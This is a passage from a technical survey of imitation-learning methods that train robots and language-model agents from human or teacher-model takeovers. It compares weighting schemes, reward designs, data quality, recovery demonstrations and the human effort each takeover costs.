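One step of the takeover now counts about nine times as much as an ordinary robot step. "Just before" the takeover means the last 15 robot actions, which is about how many the robot performed in the two seconds or so that the operator took to react to a mistake. An earlier method, intervention-weighted regression, also raised takeovers to half of the data, but it treated everything else as a single class, so it copied the robot's mistakes and gave less weight to the demonstrations.

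Liu and colleagues report that their method's success rate was 8% higher than that of the best earlier methods on two simulated tasks and 27% higher on two real-robot tasks. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method and 32 attempts. In simulation, success fell when they removed the special treatment of any one class, and when takeovers made up much more or much less than half of the data. They suggest that too low a share of takeovers wastes the corrections, while too high a share leaves too little variety.

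Takeovers were also a good guide to which runs to keep. The team limited the memory to 500 runs, at most 30% of what the robots had collected, and deleted the runs with the least human intervention first. The resulting policies performed at least as well as those trained on every run, and training took half as long.

Sirius is human-gated, and one operator supervised each task, so the 15-step cut-off reflects that person's reaction time. An agent-gated system would need a different cut-off. An expense agent that stops before filling in an unfamiliar field may have done nothing wrong in its last 15 steps, in which case giving those steps zero weight would discard good data.

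### The takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that people can often spot a mistake more easily than they can correct it. The method, also called RLIF, learns from the person's decision to step in, regardless of how well they then act. The robot's last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise its total reward, which here means minimising takeovers.

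In the gear run, only step 55 gets the penalty, although the robot went wrong at step 41. Reinforcement learning values each action by the rewards that follow it, so the penalty also lowers the value of the earlier mistake. With a discount of 0.99 per step and no takeover after step 55, the tilt at step 41 has a value of −0.99¹⁴, or about −0.87. A straight approach that leads to no takeover has a value of 0, so the policy learns to prefer it.

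Luo and colleagues also derive a bound that separates an expert's skill at acting from their skill at judging. Let G be the gap between a policy's expected total reward and the best possible. Then

G(RLIF) ≤ min(G(expert's actions), G(expert's standard)) + δε / (1 − γ).

The "standard" is the policy the expert has in mind when judging the robot. The expert steps in when the robot's action is worse by more than δ. ε is the rate at which the robot disagrees with the expert or the standard, and γ is the discount factor. For DAgger, the first term is G(expert's actions), so a clumsy expert limits what the robot can learn even if that expert judges very well. The bound assumes that the expert would not interrupt their own actions.

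Simulations that used trained policies as experts are consistent with this. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, one expert scored about 15 on a scale where a good policy scores 100. A separate, better-informed network decided when that expert would step in. With this expert, RLIF reached 108 and HG-DAgger reached 25. A human operator supervised two tests on a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes, the arm inserted a peg with a 1.5 mm tolerance every time. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth with 95% success.

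Agent gating would weaken this signal, because the −1 would mark the moments when the agent's own trigger fired. An error that didn't set off the trigger would get a reward of 0, the same as a good step.

### Learning from good and bad steps alike

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains on all the steps but tells the policy which ones went well. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, apply this to a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Their method, RECAP, works in rounds:

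1. Robots attempt the task. People mark each run as a success or a failure, and an operator watches some of the runs and takes over when needed.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the runs to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The software compares what happened after each action with that prediction. The difference is the action's *advantage*.
4. The policy trains on every action, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input.
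5. In use, the input always contains "Advantage: positive".

Each step costs a reward of −1, and a failed run ends with a large extra penalty. The value V of a situation is therefore minus the expected number of remaining steps, and the advantage over the next n steps is

A = (rewards over the n steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before).

Suppose the value function predicts 20 more steps just before the robot tilts the gear and 30 more when the person takes over 15 steps later. Then A = −15 − 30 + 20 = −25, because the robot spent 15 steps and ended up 10 steps further from the finish. If the prediction had instead fallen from 40 steps to 25 in the same time, A would be 0, meaning the robot progressed exactly as well as expected.

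An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the team usually set so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own runs qualified. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they allowed only about 10%, because the policy already succeeded but was slow. The crooked pushing stays in the training data, but as an example of what to do when the input is "negative".

RECAP gives the person's actions the positive label whatever their estimated advantage. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if human corrections are always good, but they also warn that even expert operators are inconsistent. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to a humanoid robot for shops, keeps this rule.

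RECAP's 50-step look-ahead can also mislabel a mistake when a person rescues the run. In the gear run, it reaches past the takeover to the end. At step 55 the value function predicts about 30 more steps, but the person corrects the error quickly and the run ends after 26 more. The last crooked push then looks slightly better than predicted and could get a positive label. Sirius avoids this by giving no weight to the steps just before a takeover.

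RECAP more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour for espresso making and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from takeovers. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 autonomous runs and 360 with takeovers, and output per hour fell at first, then doubled. But output also rose by 50% for T-shirts and shorts after two rounds without takeovers. In another test without takeovers, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up in 97% of attempts. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone, and they leave speed and finer details to the robot's own practice.

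### Bonuses and weights based on progress

Two papers from late 2026 question whether a person's steps should be approved automatically. For *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) first recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in three tasks. Judged by a well-trained reference policy, the robot's current action was about equally good whether or not the person stepped in. People instead took over when progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. Their corrections were often imperfect and sometimes used a different solution from the one the robot was learning, such as grasping an object from the other side.

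Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. The robot receives the ordinary task reward, plus a small bonus b for each step the person takes. This bonus can teach the robot to make mistakes that lead to a takeover. If b is 0.5 and the discount is 0.99, a ten-step takeover is worth up to 4.7 in bonuses, while success might be worth 1. Reinforcement learning would pass the value of those bonuses back to the mistake that led to the takeover.

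To prevent this, Q-OIL trains two value functions. One, Q_task, learns from the task reward alone. The other, which guides the policy, learns the target

Q_bonus(s, a) = task reward + bonus + γ · Q_task(next situation).

The bonus raises the value of the person's step but not of earlier steps, because the value of the next situation comes from Q_task. When a single value function was used instead, success fell as the bonus grew, whereas with two it was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

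Four people then supervised two simulated tasks under six training methods, and Q-OIL gave the best results. RLIF failed to learn within the allotted time. It had worked with a human operator in the RLIF paper's robot tests, so its failure here may be due to the tasks and the time limit. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none for a method that combined cloning and reinforcement learning without a bonus. One person supervised each of the other real-robot tasks. Unlike RLIF, Q-OIL needs a way to detect that the task has succeeded.

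The second method drops the distinction between person and robot when it sets the weights. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, measure whether each short sequence of movements brought the task closer to completion. They treat moments from all the recorded runs as points on a map, with links between consecutive moments and between moments from different runs that look alike and have the gripper in the same state. A standard shortest-path search then finds the fewest steps R from each point to a success. The progress score is

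p = 1 − R / R_max,

where R_max is a high percentile of R over the data. If Δ is the change in p over a sequence, the weight is

w = 1 + β · tanh(κΔ), kept within fixed limits,

where β and κ set the size and sensitivity of the increase. The weight is 0 if Δ is too small or progress dips too far along the way.

Suppose R_max is 100. In the gear run, R rises from 20 to 30 during the crooked pushing, so Δ is −0.10 and the weight is 0. R then falls from 30 to 15 during the takeover, so Δ is +0.15 and the weight is above 1. If the person had made no progress, those steps would also get a weight of 0, whereas RECAP would label them positive. A failed run can also contribute if part of it moved towards a point from which another run succeeded.

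The map also offers a check on Sirius's rule. On one assembly task, robot steps just before a takeover received 42% of the average weight of normal steps, even though the formula does not use the timing of takeovers. Those steps were generally worse, as Sirius assumes, but some were still useful.

On four tasks, including fitting a memory stick into its slot, the graph method reached 91% success after a few rounds and beat continued training on equally weighted takeover data. Its main weaknesses are that moments that look alike can create false shortcuts when the robot cannot get from one to the other, and that the shortest path is not always the safest.

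### When a stronger model takes over

For language-model agents, the "expert" in the main studies is another model. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, trained small models to fix bugs in software. They call the small model the student. Each training run works like this:

1. The software draws a switching turn at random between 0 and 30.
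2. The student works on the bug until that turn. If it submits a fix earlier, the software discards the run.
3. The expert model takes over and continues to the end. It sees the earlier turns, rewritten in its own format, but receives no notice that another model produced them.
4. The software tests the fix and discards the run if any test fails.
5. It also discards repetitive runs, in which an agent takes the same action three times in a row or issues at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.
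6. The student trains on the expert's turns only. Its own turns remain in the text as context, but the loss gives them a weight of 0, which is called *masking*.

In one run, the student searched for the bug for 29 turns without finding it. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. The student learned from the expert's turns how to recover from its own failed search, which a run by the expert alone would not have shown.

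The evaluation, done in 2025, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Compared with training on complete expert runs, corrections raised the success rate by a relative 14% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. The larger model's rate rose from about 34.4% to 39.0%, or 23 more problems, when about half of the training runs were corrections and the rest were complete expert runs. This mixture worked better than either kind alone. With more expert runs in the mixture, the rate reached 40.0%.

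Poor filtering could cancel the benefit. The next table shows success rates. The smaller model's results come from a different set of problems, SWE-bench Lite.

| Training | 7 billion parameters (Lite) | 32 billion parameters (Verified) |
|---|---|---|
| None on corrections | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Full method | 17% | 40.0% |
| Without masking | 17% | 31.8% |
| Without removing repetitive runs | 11% | 36.4% |

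The repetitive runs made up only 8.5% of the data for the smaller model and 3.6% for the larger one, and all of them had produced a working fix. Some bugs are so easy that an agent stuck in a loop still solves them eventually. Yet including these runs left the smaller model worse than before training. A run can therefore succeed even if some of its steps aren't worth copying. The graph method supports the same conclusion for robots.

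The larger model lost nearly all its gain without masking, but masking made no difference to the smaller one. Sirius, by contrast, benefits from keeping the robot's ordinary steps at a reduced weight. Lauffer and colleagues think their approach could also work with human experts but did not test this. A person who took over would have to finish the whole bug fix, because the expert never gives control back.

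*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, from May 2026, uses more of each run. In that study, Li and colleagues followed DAgger in having the teacher model supply an action at *every* turn, including the student's. The student trained on all of these answers with equal weight. The team tried two ways of sharing control:

- DAgger's weighted coin toss decides who acts at each turn, and the teacher's share falls over the course of training.
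- The student acts up to a randomly chosen turn and the teacher finishes the run. The student's part grows over the course of training.

The results below cover 466 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The strongest competing method is on-policy distillation, in which the student always acts and the teacher scores the student's words.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
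|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Complete teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Coin toss at each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The coin toss beat distillation modestly, by 17 or 18 problems for each model. It helped most early in training. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller model solved 20 of 100 test problems with either way of sharing control and 13 with distillation, probably because a weak student working alone soon gets into situations where it can learn little of use. A model can easily supply an answer at every turn, but a person doing so would face DAgger's original problem of labelling actions without being in control. Short teacher contributions also have a drawback, whose size depends on how often the teacher must read the history.

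### Random and targeted switching

In both studies, the switch is random and the student never asks for help. The results therefore show that continuing from a student's own situations can produce useful data, but they don't show that an uncertain agent picks good moments for a takeover.

Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, do use uncertainty. Their method, SAGE, trains a small policy for games and navigation tasks, with a large vision-language model as the teacher. The trigger is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, divided by its maximum:

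Ĥ = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s) / log(number of actions).

With four actions, Ĥ is 1 when each has a probability of 25% and about 0.12 when one has 97% and the others have 1% each. When Ĥ exceeds a fixed threshold, the software carries out the teacher's action instead of the policy's.

SAGE then splits the recording by who acted, training the policy on its own steps by reinforcement learning and on the teacher's steps by weighted imitation. A value function learns from both. The weight of a teacher's step is exp(A/τ), capped at 20, where A is the step's estimated advantage and τ controls how sharply the weight rises with A. Actions that led to good results therefore count for more. The weighting matters because copying a wrong action also makes the policy more confident in it, and so less likely to ask for help in similar situations. Early in training, however, the value function's estimates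 are too inaccurate to separate good advice from bad.

SAGE clearly beat reinforcement learning without a teacher on several tasks, including matching cards and finding a requested object, and in some cases the finished policy outperformed its teacher. Its main baselines consult the teacher at every step, don't consult it at all, or consult it only to compare outcomes, so they do not show whether the same number of calls at random moments would have worked as well.

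The RLIF experiments come closer to such a test, although their targeted takeovers depend on the expert's judgement rather than the agent's uncertainty. The experts are trained policies, and the scores below are averages over three levels of expert skill.

| Task | RLIF, targeted | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger, targeted | HG-DAgger, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | 78 | 35 | 54 | 38 |
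| Walking | 104 | 67 | 37 | 67 |
| Hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 | 51 |

Good timing helped RLIF on every task, as expected, because RLIF learns from when the expert takes over. For HG-DAgger, which only copies the expert, random takeovers worked much better than well-timed ones on walking and about as well on hopping. But the random expert had an 85% probability of taking over at each step, so it may have supplied far more actions to copy.

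Evidence from language models is just as indirect. DASH-OPD did better than random switching, but its trigger is the teacher's disagreement with the student, not the student's uncertainty. Lauffer and colleagues compared random switches at different stages, using equal numbers of runs. Success rates were 31.0% for switches up to turn 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The difference between the lowest and highest rates is eight problems out of 500, so the turn number alone seems to matter little. A trigger could still do better by picking the right turn in each run, but testing that would require comparing random and uncertainty-triggered takeovers with the same number of expert actions.

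## How good the recorded demonstrations are

Most of the training methods above copy the person's part of a takeover, and some give it extra weight. This works best if an action taken in a rescue is as good as one in an ordinary demonstration. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked this on their recordings of eight people supervising simulated robots. They scored each action a in situation s by

suboptimality(s, a) = n(s, a) / n(s, a\*).

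Here n(s, a) is the estimated number of steps to the end of the task after action a, and a\* is the action of a well-trained reference policy. If the reference action leaves 20 steps and the person's action leaves 30, the score is 1.5. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeovers averaged 3.16. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from finishing than when the person stepped in. The person's action was still better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

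The reference policy favours one way of doing the task, so a person with a different but good plan gets a poor score. But the same bias affects ordinary demonstrations, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Unlike someone giving an ordinary demonstration, a person who takes over from an agent may not know what the agent has been doing, starts from a situation no expert would have got into, often works through an awkward interface, and may not be an expert. The participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study had operated robots remotely before and watched the robot throughout, so they had some skill and knew the context. An employee whom an agent interrupts during other work has less context and would probably do worse, but the study didn't test this.

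### Fumbling at the start of a takeover

When a person takes control of a robot hand with many joints, their hand is rarely in the same pose as the robot's. If the robot copies the person immediately, its fingers jump to a new position. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) prevents these jumps by blending the person's movements with the policy's. Policies trained on the resulting corrections did 19% better on average over three tasks than policies trained on corrections from standard remote control.

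The mismatch also affects the recording. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) points out that some of the operator's first movements only align the two hands, and a policy that copies them learns a pointless movement. Software can also add errors. In the experiments for *Mulligan* (2026), a bug carried the gripper setting over from one takeover to the next and recorded it as part of the operator's first action.

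These problems are worse with a whole humanoid robot. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and university partners, describes a takeover that needs two people. A supervisor pauses the policy when failure looks likely. A motion-capture operator, who watches through a virtual-reality headset, then matches the robot's pose as closely as possible before the supervisor switches control. Even skilled operators often begin by hesitating, pulling the hand back or carrying on from a position close to failure. They can't feel what the robot touches, its joints have different limits from theirs, and the software translates their movements imperfectly. The paper calls the period before the operator starts to make steady progress the *adaptation stage*.

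The training method, also called ROVE, resembles RECAP. Each step again has a reward of −1, and a failed run without a takeover ends with −500. In a takeover, the −500 comes at the end of the adaptation stage, so the rescue can't raise the value of the steps before it. The robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling therefore both count as steps towards failure.

ROVE labels the person's actions as positive only if their estimated advantage over the next 16 steps is in the top 30%, whereas RECAP labels them as positive automatically.

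ROVE also makes the value function optimistic. If e is the target value minus the current estimate, the loss is

0.7 · e² when e is positive, and 0.3 · e² when e is negative.

Suppose that, from the same situation, half of the recorded runs finish in 100 steps and half in 300. Ordinary training would give the situation a value of −200, the average. With these weights the estimate settles at −160, which is closer to what a good operator achieves, so the slow runs fall further below it. For each task, the value function also learns from 180 head-camera videos of people doing the same job by hand, and half of those videos show failures.

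The researchers tested ROVE on erasing marks from a whiteboard (20 attempts) and putting bread into a toaster (30 attempts). HG-DAgger, which copies every action in a takeover, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone, and its robot often hesitated as the operators had. Over three rounds of takeovers, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% with the toaster. ROVE started at least level with the demonstration-only policy on both tasks, so it finished at least 35 points ahead of that policy on the whiteboard and at least 30 with the toaster. Part of that lead may come from the extra rounds of data.

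Another test shows the effect of the adaptation stage more directly, though with only 20 attempts per version. With a 50-step look-ahead, ROVE succeeded on the whiteboard in 65% of attempts. When the researchers moved the −500 to the start of the takeover, so that the fumbling counted as part of the rescue, success fell to 50%.

### When a teacher model inherits a student's run

A language model that takes over from another doesn't have to get used to any controls and can read everything that has happened so far. If it is still less confident just after the switch, the most likely cause is the situation it has inherited. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, measured this on software bugs, with a 9-billion-parameter student that started some of the runs and a 27-billion-parameter teacher that finished them. They called a turn low-confidence if the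 probability of the teacher's most probable token averaged below 90%. Of the first three turns after the switch, 35.1% were low-confidence, compared with 26.2% of all turns after the switch.

The comparison is between early and late turns of the same runs. It doesn't include the same stage in runs the teacher started itself, so some of the difference may be because the early part of a bug fix is less settled, whoever starts it.

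In Hou and colleagues' training method, the student writes a new response at some point in a stored run, and the teacher scores it token by token. A filter discards the responses for which the teacher was least confident. The table shows the student's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three training runs.

| Stored runs | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| All by the teacher | 53.7% | 54.5% |
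| About a tenth begun by the student | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The filter helped more when some runs began with the student's work, as expected if the teacher is less reliable when continuing from that work. But a two-point difference is only ten problems out of 500, and the 57.1% result has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across training runs. The filter also can't catch mistakes the teacher makes confidently.

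### Differences between people

The spread of people's actions gives a signal similar to a stated probability for each movement. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 human demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook. The movements were nearly the same while picking up the knot and varied widely where the task needed precision. The same operator can therefore be an expert at one step and not at the next.

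Their method, SiLRI, uses the spread to decide how closely the robot should copy people. It trains the policy by reinforcement learning under the condition

‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κ · σ(s),

where π(s) is the robot's action, β(s) is the average human action, σ(s) is the spread of human actions and κ is a constant. Where people agree, the robot has to stay close to them. Where they don't, it can follow the task reward instead. On the knot task, SiLRI reached a steady 100% success rate after an hour, whereas HG-DAgger's success fell to 40% as poor takeovers accumulated.

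Zhao and colleagues also had a skilled and an unskilled operator each train a robot to push a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps per successful run and the unskilled one 125. HG-DAgger's results depended heavily on the operator, with an average success rate of 63% and a lower confidence bound of 40%. SiLRI was steadier, at about 74%. There was one training run per operator, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain some of these differences.

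Operators may misjudge how much their interventions help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a robot exploring four simulated tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by choosing a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much of the tunnel the robot covered. Novices' interventions made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone, while those of intermediate and experienced operators improved coverage. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediate operators at 4.2. Choosing a destination involves less than a full takeover, only five participants were experienced, and eight of the 27 gave no usable confidence ratings. Still, the results suggest that operators'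 confidence may be an unreliable way to decide which takeovers to keep.

Two experts can also do the same task in different ways without either being wrong. One employee might deduct meals from a daily allowance by lowering the allowance, and another by adding a negative line to the claim. An agent trained on both methods could combine them and deduct the meals twice.

### Recovery

Takeovers show how to recover from mistakes, which clean demonstrations rarely do. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.7% of the sampled recordings.

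They distinguish recovery from correction by where the person takes the robot. Suppose a robot has jammed a hanger against a shirt collar. Pulling the hanger out and holding it above the shirt again is a *recovery*, because it returns the robot to a situation seen earlier in the demonstrations. Working the hanger into the collar is a *correction*, because it moves the task forward. Since a recovery may undo progress, some of the takeovers that set the task back in Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings may have been useful recoveries.

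Hu and colleagues argue that recovery is the easier skill to learn, since the robot can return to any of many familiar positions but can finish the step in only a few ways. It also lets the robot try again. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the robot recovers from 90% of its failures, its chance of success within three attempts is

0.6 × (1 + 0.36 + 0.36²) ≈ 0.89,

where 0.36 is the chance of failing and then recovering (0.4 × 0.9).

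Under the RaC method, operators must recover before they correct, and the run ends as soon as the takeover does. In simulated assembly, operators without the recovery-first rule mostly continued with the task, recording 3 to 10 frames of correction for every frame of recovery. With the rule, they recorded one or two frames of correction for every frame of recovery.

On a real two-armed robot, RaC hung a shirt on a hanger and put it on a rack in 78% of 60 attempts, using five hours of training data. One earlier system reached 75% with 89 hours of full demonstrations, and another reached about 64% with 116 hours. Those systems used other robots and models, so the comparison only roughly shows how much data RaC saves. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues needed at least twice as much data to reach the same performance with full demonstrations as with RaC. RaC also consistently beat takeovers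 in the style of HG-DAgger, which suggests that what operators are told to do matters, as well as when they take over.

Results for ROVE support the same conclusion. Adding more ordinary demonstrations improved the policy, but the robot rarely showed the recoveries that it learned when trained on takeovers.

Handbacks improved training in *DASH-OPD*, but this does not contradict the rule of ending the run, because the alternative there was a teacher that kept control to the end. In the RaC experiments, the alternative was a new run, which let operators spend their limited time on the next mistake the policy made by itself.

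### Which situations end up in the data

When each run ends after the takeover, the data contain few examples of later stages until the robot can get through the earlier ones. An agent-gated system filters the data even more, because a person sees only the situations that set off its trigger.

Suppose the expense agent handles 1,000 forms, of which 20 have the meal-deduction field. It asks for help with all 20 and with ten others. Two thirds of the takeovers concern a field that appears on 2% of forms, so an agent retrained on takeovers alone may start looking for deductions on every form. Errors the agent doesn't notice, such as a wrong currency, leave no recordings, and this gap can persist through later rounds of training. The recordings also can't show how often the agent is wrong, because nobody checked the other 970 forms.

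Even when the demonstrations cover a situation, the agent may not learn to handle variations of it. In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) retrained a robot policy on five to eight takeovers for each of three simulated kitchen tasks. Success rose by 40% when every object started in the same place as during the takeovers, but the improvement did not carry over when the objects were moved or the scene changed.

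Their own method, OopsieRecover, asks the person to explain the correction as well as perform it, for example by saying that the mug should stay upright on its way to the plate. A vision-language model turns the recording and the explanation into a cost:

cost = gate × (correction + λ · task).

The gate is 1 when the rule applies, such as when the mug is near the plate, and 0 otherwise. The correction term grows as the mug tilts, and the task term penalizes plans that make no progress. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The policy doesn't change. When a rule applies, the robot generates several plans, predicts where each would move the objects, and carries out the one with the lowest cost.

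In a simulated task with a coffee mug, rules based on eight corrections gave 84% success, while retraining on at least as many takeovers gave 28%. A real robot completed 61% of a task on average, compared with 35% for the next-best method. These gaps suggest that a recording of actions often leaves out the reason for a correction, which is its most reusable part. However, the rules can describe only positions and movements, so they would not help a robot that presses too hard.

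### Checking the recordings

Any check depends on a record of who did what. Gao and colleagues recommend storing the robot's steps before and after the takeover, what triggered it, the outcome, and both the action the policy proposed and the one the robot carried out. They also recommend recording the purpose of the takeover, because pulling the robot's arm away to protect something teaches something different from finishing the task.

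The easiest check is an outcome filter, which keeps a takeover if the task then succeeded. It misses bad steps within successful runs, such as the loops that Lauffer and colleagues had to remove, and discards good recoveries from runs that failed later for another reason. It also relies on correct success labels. Zhao and colleagues warn that an automatic success detector can have 95% precision in testing and still make many mistakes in use, so their operator corrects its labels with a foot pedal.

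A second rater can judge individual steps, but none of these robot studies reports having a second person grade the takeovers. The best evidence therefore comes from language models. Hou and colleagues had the teacher model reread each finished run and pick the 40% of its own turns that later events had best supported. Training on those turns raised the student's success rate from 53.7% to 57.3%, while training on a random 40% made no difference. With a larger model as the rater, the success rate was 57.6%. But a rater who knows the run ended well may approve of a lucky step, and a model that grades its own work is likely to repeat its misjudgements. Two human raters might also reject each other's valid solutions.

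Bahety and colleagues derive a rule from a takeover and then test it against the same takeover. The rule must assign a higher cost to the seconds before the takeover than to the person's actions, and it must trigger at least once in those seconds. The second test is easy to pass because the software sets the trigger's threshold to the lowest score from the same seconds. Neither test can show that the person was wrong to step in, since both treat the takeover as correct.

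Replay can show whether a takeover improved the result. Developers restore the situation from before the takeover, let the agent continue alone and compare the results, as Jiang and colleagues did by running their simulation forward. In one of their four tunnels, the robot covered more ground alone than with human help. An outcome filter could have approved those takeovers, because it doesn't compare the result with what would have happened without them. Replay requires a simulator or a test copy of the software, and the comparison is less reliable if that simulator or copy is inaccurate.

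A takeover can pass all of these checks and still be a poor demonstration. For example, the employee might work out the meal deduction from an email the agent can't open. The claim goes through, a second rater agrees with the figure, and a replay confirms the agent would have got it wrong. But the recording contains only the form and the number, so the agent learns to type a figure it can't work out.

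## What the demonstrations cost

Good or bad, every takeover costs a person's time, and some of that time leaves no trace in the training data. The person has to break off other work, find the right screen and read what the agent has done. In the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues rewrite LazyDAgger's formula for the burden on the person as

B = C · (L + I).

C is the number of takeovers, I is the average number of human actions in each, and L is the time it takes to switch to the person and back, measured in steps of one action.

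### Few long takeovers or many short ones

ThriftyDAgger's takeovers are rare and long, while SafeDAgger's are frequent and short. The table uses averages from successful training runs on the peg-insertion task.

| | ThriftyDAgger | SafeDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per run (C) | 0.88 | 3.89 |
| Human actions per run (C · I) | 43.6 | 19.8 |
| Human actions per takeover (I) | about 50 | about 5 |
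| Burden if a switch costs 5 steps | 48 | 39 |
| Burden if a switch costs 20 steps | 61 | 98 |

The burdens are equal when 0.88L + 43.6 = 3.89L + 19.8, which gives L = 23.8 / 3.01, or about 8 steps. In a later test on the same task, people took about 2 seconds per action, so 8 steps is roughly 16 seconds. An operator already at the controls can switch faster than that, but an employee who has to leave a spreadsheet, open the expense form and work out what went wrong probably can't. Fewer, longer takeovers would therefore be less of a burden for that employee.

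Including failed training runs raises the break-even delay to about 10.5 steps. On a second task, stacking one block on another, ThriftyDAgger needed both fewer takeovers and fewer human actions per successful run, so it required less human effort at any delay.

LazyDAgger required even less human effort on the peg task. It had about as many takeovers as ThriftyDAgger over the whole of training, but they contained only 996 human actions, roughly a quarter of ThriftyDAgger's total. It also produced a worse policy, so reducing human effort is worthwhile only if the resulting data are good enough.

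The formula also leaves out the time a person spends watching under HG-DAgger.

### Three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues then had ten people, aged 18 to 37, each supervise three simulated robots on the peg task. Everyone used all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each. With the three agent-gated methods, participants played Concentration, a card-matching memory game. When a chime sounded, they switched screens and helped the robots in the order the requests arrived. With HG-DAgger, they played no game and watched all three robots throughout.

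| Average per session | ThriftyDAgger | LazyDAgger | SafeDAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 7.9 | 10.0 | 22.1 | 10.6 |
| Human actions | 179 | 220 | 234 | 198 |
| Seconds in control | 365 | 415 | 448 | 533 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 9.2 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Pairs of cards found | 33.0 | 20.9 | 17.7 | no game |

ThriftyDAgger had the fewest takeovers and the fewest human actions, so here it placed the least burden on the person at any switching delay. The person spent about 40 seconds in control per completed task with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 81 for LazyDAgger, 149 for SafeDAgger and 104 for HG-DAgger. Including time spent watching raises the HG-DAgger figure to 155. The robots also spent less time waiting under ThriftyDAgger, which the burden formula does not include.

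Afterwards, participants rated their mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5 on a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA-TLX. Ratings were similar for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, and clearly higher for SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. Under HG-DAgger, people found it hard to track three robots at once. Under SafeDAgger, they felt that the robots kept signaling for help in nearly the same situation, and they made little progress in the game.

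Ten people and one simulated task are a small basis for general claims. A card game is also easy to drop and resume, so interruptions probably disrupt people doing harder work more than the study found.

### How long a takeover should last

A model that takes over also has a switching cost, because it has to read everything that has happened so far. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and New York University, measures this cost in money and compares takeovers of different lengths. Every teacher in the study is a language model, and the takeovers start at random steps, not when the student is unsure. The method has four steps:

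1. A small student model trains on full demonstrations by the teacher.
2. The student attempts the training tasks, and the software picks a random step in each attempt.
3. The teacher continues from that step for at most K steps.
4. The teacher's steps join the earlier demonstrations, and a fresh copy of the student trains on the whole set.

On-policy expert corrections work similarly, except that the teacher always finishes the run and the software discards runs that fail. The basic version of human takeover keeps every takeover, including those from failed runs.

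The researchers keep two accounts. One is the amount of teacher output that ends up in the training data. The other is the full price of running the teacher, including output that a filter later throws away:

cost = p_in · (N_in − N_cache) + p_cache · N_cache + p_out · N_out.

N_in and N_out are the numbers of tokens the teacher reads and writes, and each p is a price per token. N_cache counts tokens the teacher already read in its previous call, which providers charge at about a tenth of the normal reading price. Writing a token typically costs four to five times as much as reading a new one.

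Suppose the history is 10,000 tokens long, and each teacher step and each reply from the environment is 500 tokens. Reading a new token costs 1 unit, rereading an old one costs 0.1, and writing one costs 5. The first teacher step then costs 10,000 + 2,500 = 12,500 units. At the second step, the teacher rereads the 10,000 old tokens, reads 1,000 new ones and writes 500, which costs 1,000 + 1,000 + 2,500 = 4,500 units. The third step costs 4,600. A one-step takeover costs 12,500 units per step, while a three-step takeover averages 7,200 per step. The cost of first reading the history plays the same role as L in the burden formula.

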